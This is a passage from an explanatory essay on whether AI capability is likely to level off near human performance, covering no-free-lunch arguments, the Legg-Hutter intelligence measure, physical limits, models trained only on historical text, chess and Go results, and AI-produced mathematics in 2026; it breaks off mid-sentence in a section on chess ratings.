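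Speed can greatly extend an existing ability, though it may not create one. The dog example works because dogs cannot reason about chess at all, but someone who can already play will usually find better moves with more time. Language models likewise made their breakthrough on abstraction puzzles when they began to reason at length before answering.

David Deutsch's claim that no concept is permanently beyond human understanding rests on the premise that minds' hardware can differ only in speed and memory. Computer science supports that premise well. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Matthew Fox (2024) argues that no machine, however intelligent, will compute anything that a Turing machine cannot, because physics seems to offer no process that could.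 At most, a machine could get the answer in fewer steps, as a quantum computer would when factoring large numbers. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time can also follow a Turing machine's rules.

Those allowances are enormous. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of work by a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Some computer proofs are also too long for a person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured red or blue, at least one Pythagorean triple (a set such as 3, 4 and 5) must be all one colour. Their proof took up 200 terabytes, and a person reading 25 characters a second would need about 250,000 years to finish it.

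Deutsch can answer that understanding a proof doesn't require reading every line. People can grasp why the method works and leave the checking to a computer, as mathematicians did in this case. They can also make up for limited memory by writing things down. But if an idea depends on how a thousand quantities affect one another at once, someone who must keep looking things up may never see the pattern.

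Even if people and machines can compute the same things, they may not be able to understand the same things. A clerk could carry out every step of a chess program by hand without learning why its moves are good. Deutsch therefore needs the further claim that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, and that people have it. He may be right, but this doesn't follow from any theorem about computers.

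Even if he is right, a system that found in a week an explanation that would take human physicists a century would far outperform them.

### Trade-offs and free lunches

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) suggests that human intelligence may already be near the limit, asking, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to be finite, so he expects intelligence to be finite too. He also thinks that no mind can be good at everything, because engineering always involves trade-offs. He points out that machines as a class surpass people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person can do.

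Erik Hoel takes this further in his essay *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, arguing that improving one mental skill tends to impair others, so specialists will always beat a general mind. The title alludes to the "no free lunch" theorems, which people often cite as proof that general superintelligence is impossible.

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* (Grigoryan, 2026) states it as the claim that no optimisation method outperforms any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, so there are eight ways to fill them. If the first two boxes both contain a 1, two possibilities remain, one with a 1 in the third box and one with a 0. Guessing that the pattern will continue is right in one of the two, and so is guessing that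 it will break. The same is true whatever the first two boxes contain, so averaged over all eight possibilities, seeing them doesn't help to predict the third.

The result depends on counting every possible world equally, and nearly all possible worlds are noise. There are 2<sup>100</sup> ways to fill 100 boxes, but fewer than 2<sup>80</sup> descriptions shorter than 80 bits. So fewer than one arrangement in a million is patterned enough to be described over 20% more briefly than by listing the contents. But our world has regular laws, and a mind that expects them to stay regular will do better than one that doesn't.

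*What are the no free lunch theorems*, an explainer on LessWrong, concludes that a general AI needs to do well only in our universe. Grigoryan warns against confusing "no algorithm is universally best" with "no better algorithm exists for my problem". If the theorems ruled out machines that understand this world better than people do, they would also rule out people who understand it better than worms do.

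Real minds face trade-offs with or without a theorem, because when the number of neurons or chips is fixed, those used for one task are not available for another. But adding more can improve everything at once. Carlsmith compares this to housing, where houses differ in many ways but a mansion can still be better than a shack. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a detailed reply to Kelly and Hoel, the blogger Kaura points out that human brains devote much of their capacity to running a body and managing social life, which a machine could give up in exchange for better reasoning. A machine might also switch between styles of thought to suit the task, while a person is stuck with one balance between, say, memory and creativity.

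Specialists are less of a problem than Hoel suggests, because a general system can use them. A program that sends chess positions to a chess engine and protein sequences to a protein model gets specialist results in both fields. Kelly himself expects AI to develop into "societies" of different kinds of thinking. A society of programs that together beat people at everything would have passed human level, whether or not we call it one mind.

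The post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the more serious possibility that extending intelligence to new areas is very hard. Companies and governments know far more than any of their members, yet they still have blind spots. If the difficulty rises steeply with each new area, machines could be brilliant in many fields and still fall short of people in others. Nobody has proved this, and although the uneven abilities of current AI are compatible with it, they have other explanations, such as a lack of suitable training data.

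### A maximum score for intelligence

The measure of intelligence that Genewein and colleagues use comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It avoids the problem of equally likely worlds by giving simple ones more weight. An agent *π* scores

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore counts 1/1,024 as much.

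AIXI, the theoretical agent with the top score, considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far and gives shorter programs more weight. After seeing 010101, for instance, it would give a lot of weight to the short program "repeat 01" and expect a 0 next. It then works out which plan would earn the most reward on average across these programs, takes the first step, drops any programs that the result contradicts, and plans again. AIXI also experiments without special instructions, because an action that reveals how the world works often leads to more reward later.

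Hutter uses two games to illustrate what a maximum score can mean. In a world that contained only noughts and crosses, an ordinary person could learn to play perfectly, and no superior mind could do better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end, but that would take far too long, so players can keep improving without ever reaching perfect play.

Human life as a whole might resemble either game. Hutter doubts that people are near the top of the scale but says he cannot rule it out. He notes that behaviour that seemed irrational has often turned out to be sensible once someone identified the right goal. Nobody can settle the question by working out a human score from the formula, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment.

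A system that scores close to the maximum may still have more room to improve than its score suggests. A system that gets 99% of steps right makes a mistake about once in 100 steps. At 99.9%, it makes one in 1,000 and can usually finish jobs it would have failed before. Ord uses reliability to show how progress can look bounded on one scale and unlimited on another. The percentage cannot exceed 100, but the average time between mistakes can keep growing without limit. Hutter makes a similar point about competition, where a tiny advantage can decide who wins everything.

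### Whether the limit could lie near us

Walsh sees no reason to suppose either that human intelligence is close to a limit or that the limit must be far above it. Complex systems can have limits that nobody would guess from their parts. His example is Dunbar's number, an observed relationship between primates' brain size and the size of their social groups, which suggests that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships.

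The example weakens his argument, because a limit that depends on brain size would change if the brain got bigger. He also treats the possibilities as more evenly balanced than they are. If we have no idea where the limit is, it could be anywhere from about human level to immensely far above it, and nothing we know makes human level the most likely. Calories and the width of the pelvis helped determine how intelligent people became, and we know of no reason why that level should match the limit set by mathematics and physics.

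David Chalmers made a similar argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the paper Hutter was responding to. He accepted that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but saw little reason to think that people are near that limit. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had come close to it so recently. Walsh himself forecast superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of 2016. He was arguing against the idea of runaway growth, so those who cite him in support of a ceiling at human level leave out part of his view.

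### Limits that any mind would face

Known physical limits on computation are extremely high. According to Bremermann's limit, a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second. For the mass of a brain, that is some 10<sup>35</sup> times the estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and nobody expects to build a computer that comes close to it. The speed of light is a more practical constraint, because light travels only 15 centimetres in one tick of a 2-gigahertz clock. The parts of a large computer must therefore work separately for hundreds of ticks at a time, but brains have comparable delays and still function as one mind.

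Hard problems set tighter limits. If solving a puzzle with *n* pieces always takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more pieces in the same time, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Walsh counts such problems among the best reasons to doubt that exponential progress in computing will bring exponential progress in ability. However, the worst cases are often rare, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often work well with far less computation.

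Prediction has a similar limit in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise add only 20 days to its useful range, even for a superintelligence. Clever analysis also cannot fully make up for scarce data. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and analyzing their answers further will not reveal what everyone else would have said.

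Learning about the physical world also requires experiments and observation, and Kelly calls the neglect of this "thinkism". Cells take days or months to respond to a treatment, and physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would still need a collider to discover new particles. Simulations help, but Kelly argues that they can run faster than reality only by leaving something out.

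Abstraction works by leaving out details that don't matter. Astronomers can compute the date of an eclipse centuries away in a fraction of a second because they can ignore almost everything about the Moon except its motion. Abstraction can't speed up prediction this way when no detail can safely be ignored. Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn what they will do is to work through every step. A better mind could find shortcuts that people have missed in other systems, but it could not find one for these processes because none exists.

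On some tasks, the ceiling is close to human level. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no mind could predict a fair coin toss better than we do. But most human work leaves much more room for improvement. A researcher who chose better experiments would reach a cure in fewer trials, even if each trial still took a year.

### How progress could stall far below the limit

Machines might still stop near human level without reaching any ultimate limit. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which self-improving AI could level off. The last column of the table covers whether each ceiling is connected to human ability.

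| Source of the ceiling | Example | Connection with human level |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner still needs experiments and can lose an unfair game | On some tasks |
| Matter and energy | The solar system has only one star | None |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | None known |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may waste most of its compute | Unclear |
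| Training data | Much human skill is hard to put into words | People produced most of the data |
| The starting system | The first AI may be unable to improve itself very far | Possible |

Several of these obstacles could stop progress long before physical limits do. A system could also become so large and complicated that each addition causes as many problems as it solves.

Diminishing returns can stop progress even if improvement never ends. Walsh imagines a system whose gains keep halving. If its first redesign raises its intelligence by 50% of the starting level, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total is

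1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …,

which never gets past 2. Gains that shrink more slowly behave differently. The total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit, but it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. A system that improved in this way would have no ceiling in theory, yet to anyone watching it would appear to have stopped.

For this reason, a plateau would not by itself confirm the ceiling argument. Ord points out that separate attempts might level off at different heights. Training data sets the ceiling most likely to hold machines near human level.

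## Whether learning from human material holds machines at human level

A language model learns by predicting what people have written. Before Copernicus, nearly everyone who wrote about the planets put the Earth at the centre, so a model that predicted their writing well would put it there too. This suggests an argument for a ceiling that doesn't depend on biology. Training on human material teaches a model human concepts and rewards it for using them as people do, so the model may never get beyond them.

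Text can contain patterns that the people who wrote it did not understand, and the argument for a human-level limit is weaker if it assumes otherwise. Tide tables, share prices and DNA sequences are all text. A model that predicted tide tables perfectly would have to capture the regular pull of the Moon and the Sun, whether or not the clerk who compiled them knew about it. But most of what people write is about things they already have words for.

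### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues credit the idea of an abstraction barrier to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that symbols have meaning because someone who experiences the world has connected them to it. A new basic concept, as "force" once was, would therefore need an experiencing agent to make a new connection. On this view, today's models learn and recombine concepts that people have already put into symbols. Their benchmark scores rise quickly because the benchmarks contain problems that people have defined and can check.

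To illustrate the hypothesis, suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as usual, but the text contained only scientific knowledge from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

They are probably right, but no person got from Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, to general relativity, completed in 1915, alone either. In between, thousands of people built instruments, ran experiments and passed on what they had learned. A fairer experiment would let copies of the model do the same. Genewein and colleagues accept that a machine might form concepts by interacting with the world, but point out that it would have to test them at the speed of real experiments. That would slow machines' progress without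 limiting how far they could eventually get.

Some evidence also suggests that machines can extract concepts from data. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a system, not a language model, that recovered the Sun-centred solar system, Newton's law of gravity, Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Pauli's account of electron spin. However, the system's designers chose examples whose answers they already knew, and they could recognise the right concepts among its redundant internal variables because those concepts are in textbooks.

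Even if the barrier exists, it would not limit machines to human level in general. A machine limited by it could outperform everyone at work that uses existing concepts and still be worse than the best scientists at forming new ones. Most people never add a concept to science, so such a machine could match the median adult, and probably the median expert, across most tasks. Genewein and colleagues also expect that large groups of these machines might outperform human organisations.

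### Three kinds of inference

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument in *LLMs can't jump* and describes more precisely what is missing. Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans.

| Inference | What the reasoner knows | What the reasoner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from it | These beans are white |
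| Induction | These beans came from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans came from this bag |

Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot make the abductive "jump" to new axioms. Abduction proposes a possible explanation for the facts, and Zahavy extends it to cases where the reasoner also has to invent a new rule. Of the three kinds of reasoning, only deduction guarantees a true conclusion if its premises are true.

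Zahavy counts ARC puzzles as abduction because they give too few examples for statistics, and the best models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the first two sets. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that he distinguishes choosing among known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease, from inventing one that nobody has yet put into words. He concedes that language models can do the first, so his claim covers only the second.

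### Einstein without an error to correct

Zahavy's example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet, Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might also have added Vulcan to explain the drift. The measurement of starlight bending near the Sun, which helped to confirm Einstein's theory, came years after he formulated it.

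Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When she lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at once, so they appear to fall together. From inside, she cannot tell the acceleration from gravity. Einstein concluded that the two are locally equivalent. Zahavy believes that this idea depended on remembered physical sensation, which a language model lacks. He suggests training AI in interactive simulations of the physical world, where it could cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens.

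He thinks a modern model could plausibly manage the other steps and derive the theory if it started with Einstein's assumptions. It might even have avoided a mistake that took Einstein two years to correct. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but abandoned them because they wrongly concluded that the equations would not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

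The weak point in Zahavy's argument is the claim that Einstein had nothing to correct. Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance, which clashed with the theory of electromagnetic fields, and Zahavy thinks an AI could find such a contradiction in the scientific literature. Newton's theory also didn't explain why an object's resistance to being pushed equals its response to gravity, a coincidence that experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion. A system that looked for inconsistencies and coincidences would have had plenty to work on. Zahavy replies, correctly, that finding a contradiction is different from finding the axioms that resolve it. That difference makes the jump difficult, but it doesn't show that language models are incapable of it.

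It is also unclear whether Einstein's jump required sensation. He expressed the crucial fact, that a person in free fall feels no weight, in one sentence. He may well have needed his bodily imagination to see why it mattered, but a different kind of mind might reach the same insight another way.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) offers a second case, in which the old theory failed badly. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that energy comes in discrete amounts, *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* a constant. The paper argues that a contradiction this severe makes new axioms necessary, and that accumulated data did not drive Planck's discovery. But Planck first found a formula that matched new measurements from Berlin, and only then introduced discrete energies to justify it, so ordinary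 pattern-fitting contributed to the discovery.

### Models that have read only old books

The thought experiment suggests training a model on texts from before a discovery and testing whether it can make the discovery. Asking a modern model to pretend it lacks later knowledge is no substitute, because the prompt doesn't reliably remove that knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a survey of historical models.

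An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how easily memory can be mistaken for insight. The researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters (adjustable weights) five episodes, each with two competing explanations. The model had to identify which explanation reinterpreted the subject, as Einstein's did by dispensing with the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Three episodes were historical, and the researchers made up the other two.

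| Episode | With the real names | With the names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| The two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model showed no skill once the names were disguised. It still recognised relativity because the algebra is famous whatever letters it uses. Without that episode, its score with disguised names was about 35%. The test is small, with 12 attempts per episode in each condition, and stronger models may do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a modern model's fluent account of Einstein's reasoning as evidence that the model could have reasoned that way itself.

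*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest model in the survey that learned only from old texts. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from before 1931. Levine and colleagues ask whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computation, but so far they have reported a more modest test. They showed models trained on old texts a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each of a series of new problems. These models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though the larger old-text models did slightly better than the smaller ones. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best answer, talkie had seen a program that encoded a message by moving each letter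 five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. That suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation, but falls far short of inventing a new one.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is a more direct attempt. It has about 3 billion parameters and learned from 22 billion tokens of mostly nineteenth-century text. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained further, with reinforcement learning, to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as radioactive decay and the way light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

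That score is weak evidence. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model had seen some text from after 1900, and *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes further training on physics up to 1905, the year Einstein published special relativity. Hla has since built a version with a stricter cutoff. The test also gives the model the anomalies, whereas part of a scientist's work is choosing which observations to worry about.

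It is hard to keep later information out of historical models. talkie can give information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany because some later text slipped through the filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 to test whether historical models can recall events from after their cutoff, and to measure how surprising descriptions of the events are to the models. Surprise rises around the cutoff, as it should. Later stages of training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie trained this way wrote in modern-style numbered lists.

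Nobody in these projects has yet found a clear case of a historical model making a discovery that came after its training text was written, but the models are small. Levine and colleagues estimate that the available historical text would be enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. We could learn little about the barrier from the failure of a model that weak.

### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

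Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go further and claim that nobody can feasibly produce human-like cognition by learning from data. They imagine an engineer who has perfect samples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method. She has to find a program, no larger than a given size, that does at least slightly better than chance at picking behaviour a person might choose.

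Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can do this efficiently for every possible source of samples. Such a method could also distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits better than chance, a problem known to be extremely hard. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that problems this hard (called NP-hard) have no fast solution, even with the help of random choices. The time required would then grow so steeply with the length of the situations that no realistic increase in computing power could keep up. They conclude that present systems, however convincing, can only be "decoys".

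Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He accepts the mathematics of the hard problem but objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers every source of samples, including ones designed to defeat a learner, while human behaviour is one particular source with a lot of structure. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and analysing which patterns a given learning method finds easily.

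This objection looks decisive against the broad conclusion. The proof uses no facts about people, so a parallel proof would show that machines cannot feasibly learn to label photographs, which they do very well. Defenders can fairly reply that nobody has proved human behaviour to be one of the easy cases, but that leaves open the question the theorem was supposed to settle.

If the theorem applied, it would stop machines from becoming human-like, which would count against the extrapolation argument. But it would still allow a machine that thought quite differently to outperform people, so it is a poor argument for a ceiling at human level.

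### How a predictor can beat its sources

A model that imitates people can outperform all of them if their mistakes differ. Suppose many chess players face the same position, and each has a 40% chance of finding the best move and a 5% chance of choosing each of twelve worse ones. A model that predicts the players perfectly learns these probabilities. If it picks moves at random with those probabilities, it also finds the best move 40% of the time.

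Developers can make the model favour likelier moves by lowering a setting called temperature, *T*. The chance of choosing move *i* becomes

*p*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>1/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>1/*T*</sup>,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is its original probability and the sum runs over all the moves. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the model finds the best move 84% of the time, and at *T* = 0.25 more than 99%. No single player is that reliable. In effect, the model holds a vote among all the players, and their scattered errors lose.

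Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of human chess games and found that, at low temperature, it sometimes played better than every player in its data. The effect was strongest when those players were weak. But a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, about club level, did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in the data.

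Voting removes only mistakes that people don't share. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a model sampled at low temperature will make the same mistake nearly every time. A vote among astronomers before Copernicus would have put the Earth at the centre. Averaging can therefore make a model better than its sources at using their concepts, but it doesn't help with concepts they all lack.

Models can also produce true statements that nobody has written down. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, start from an old statistical rule. If eight of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be a new species is about 8%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how much of its output should be statements absent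 from that data.

Some of those new statements will be true and others will be hallucinations. If a share *γ* of the plausible ones the model produces are true, it makes *γ*/(1 − *γ*) discoveries for each hallucination. That is one discovery per hallucination when *γ* is a half, and one per nine hallucinations when *γ* is a tenth.

To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on datasets with different shares of one-off facts. The models had to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, or changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. The correct answers came from data newer than the models' training data. Models trained on a larger share of one-off facts gave more correct answers in both fields, so training data seems to control how often a model discovers something without preventing discovery altogether.

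But these discoveries use familiar building blocks, such as the chemical elements. The theory assumes a fixed list of possible statements, each either true or false. A new concept would add statements to the list, so neither the theory nor the experiments can show whether a model could form one.

### AlphaGo Zero and learning without examples

Models can also be trained without imitating people. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone. It began with random play and improved over repeated rounds of training.

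1. A neural network looks at the board and gives each move a probability, **p**, and estimates who will win, *v*.
2. A search uses the network to explore how the game might continue, with 1,600 simulations for each move. It produces better move probabilities, **π**, because it has looked at consequences.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the result, *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
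4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards those of the search, and its estimates towards the real results.
5. The improved network guides the next search, and the loop starts again.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

(*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *π*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The loop isn't circular, because the rules supply new information every time they decide a game.

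Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network, AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it at playing Go within a day. AlphaGo Zero also learned in an unusual order. It rediscovered standard opening sequences and later used others more often, but it took a long time to learn ladders, chases across the board that human beginners are taught in their first lessons.

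Some evidence suggests that this kind of training can produce new concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, for patterns that it used but that did not appear in human games. They turned these into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters, who solved more of them after studying AlphaZero's choices. If the patterns count as concepts, a machine formed them and people then learned them. However, they concern a board game, and people had supplied its rules and goal.

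Unlike AlphaGo Zero's training, reinforcement learning for language models begins with a model already full of human concepts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the original models solved at least as many problems as the retrained ones when both had many attempts. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally. This supports the idea of a barrier, but the models were modest ones from 2025, and developers have since greatly increased this training.

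### Research mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the field where AI has most clearly gone beyond its training material, because that material doesn't contain solutions to open problems. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI system produced a counterexample in 2026. Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and seven other mathematicians wrote a companion paper, which *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists as human-verified. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that frontier models also contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when systems of polynomials can be reversed.

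The most prominent claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that it can. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that OpenAI's system found a vortex that spirals inwards and speeds up without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI claims to have settled the two of the Clay Institute's four versions of the problem that allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid. Such a proof leaves open whether the flow can break down without one.

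OpenAI has published a version of the proof in Lean, a computer language in which software checks every logical step. This makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the Clay problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported soon after the announcement that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. However, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) already treated the problem as solved.

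It is also uncertain how much the system owed to people. OpenAI stepped up its effort after hearing a rumour that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem, which turned out to concern a different set of fluid equations. Even a rumour is useful, because it suggests that a line of attack works. Joseph Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that mathematicians were exchanging rumours about the proof's origins, and that OpenAI denies all the allegations.

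Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may owe its superhuman results only to speed and memory, and the scale of the search fits that view. About 10,000 agents (copies of a model that act on their own) worked for 88 hours and generated roughly 130 billion tokens. A person writing 1,000 words a day would need more than 250,000 years to produce as much.

On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. The Next Web reported that the collection includes a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems. Mathematicians will need much longer than a day to work out which results matter.

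These results refute the crudest form of the ceiling argument, in which a model can only repeat or average what people have written. They are weaker evidence that a model can form new concepts. People posed the questions, and a counterexample or a special vortex can answer a question using only the concepts already in it. In the 1830s, by contrast, Évariste Galois used the idea of a group to explain why no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Groups describe symmetry, and mathematicians now use them throughout their subject, as do physicists and chemists in theirs. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the press coverage mentions a comparable idea from its system. The proofs might still contain one that nobody has recognized, since mathematicians took decades to see how much Galois had found.

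The results don't refute Zahavy either. He had already accepted that machines can deduce, and he limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences. But he thinks mathematics also needs the abductive jump, so a new mathematical concept from a language model would count against his view.

### What would decide the matter

"New concept" and "recombination" need to be defined first, because every concept draws on earlier ones. Newton's idea of force drew on Galileo and Kepler, but we still call it new because it explained falling apples, tides and the motion of planets at once. A reasonable test of whether a concept is new is whether it solves problems it wasn't made for.

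The best experiment would use a much stronger historical model than any that exists, with a cutoff that outsiders had checked for leaks. The researchers would give it the measurements that the original discoverers had, or a simulated laboratory, but no hint about which results mattered. They would score its theories on how well they predicted the results of further experiments, because a judge who looked for the textbook answer could steer the model towards it. A single success might be due to luck or a leak, but success in several unrelated episodes would refute the abstraction barrier.

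Failure would be harder to interpret. It would be evidence for the barrier only if the model was otherwise good at science, and there may not be enough old text to train one that good. Current models would provide more persuasive evidence for the barrier if they kept solving open problems by the hundred for years while every concept in their proofs still came from people. Evidence against the barrier would be just as recognisable, because specialists would be teaching students a definition that a machine had introduced and that they could no longer work without.

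## What happened where machines passed human performance

If human level were a natural stopping point, progress should slow as machines reach it. Machines have already passed the best people at several tasks, and some of the records are long enough to show whether progress slowed afterward.

### The "no human ceiling" assumption

In planning for safe AI, Shah and colleagues assume there is "no human ceiling", meaning AI will keep improving at a task after it has matched the most capable person. They argue that machines are already superhuman at some tasks, that AI systems are becoming more general, and that there seems to be no principled reason for progress to stop at the level of the best people.

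Most evidence of superhuman performance comes from specialised programs. IBM's Watson beat two of the strongest players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it could not have played chess. Shah and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 as evidence that systems are becoming more general. This single model reached the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems, ranked among the top 500 American students in a qualifier for the mathematics olympiad, and beat people with doctorates on graduate-level science questions. They acknowledged in 2025 that general systems were still well below experts on many tasks. That gap has since narrowed, most visibly in research mathematics.

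The claim that there is no principled reason for AI to stop at human level matters most for the ceiling argument, but it has the weakest support. Shah and colleagues searched for such a reason, found none, and call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". Their failure to find one shows little because they don't describe the search, so we can't judge how thorough it was. They add that many superhuman programs work quite differently from people, so the limits of human methods need not apply to them, and that AI has so far improved as developers added compute.

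*How Smart Are Humans?*, a speculative post on LessWrong, suggests that most of the gap between human and animal intelligence might come from language, which lets people pool what they know and pass it on. People often infer from that gap that intelligence can go far beyond ours. But if we were only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates apart from language, the gap would reflect a gain that could happen only once, and our brains might already use nearly the most efficient methods available. Machines might then become geniuses that we could still understand.

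The post's author accepts that machines would still have great advantages in speed, memory and copying, so even this argument puts the limit above human level.

### Chess ratings above the human record

Chess offers the longest record. In the Elo system, each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. Beginners have about 800 points. The highest human rating is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, and Shah and colleagues give 3643 for the best chess program, or engine, in 2024. The engine's expected score per game against Carlsen at his peak is

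*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(3643 − 2882)/400</sup>) ≈ 0.988.

The 98.8% that Shah and colleagues call a win rate is an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win. An engine that won 97.6% of its games and drew the rest would have the same score as one that won 98.8% and lost the rest. The figure is also an extrapolation, because the eng
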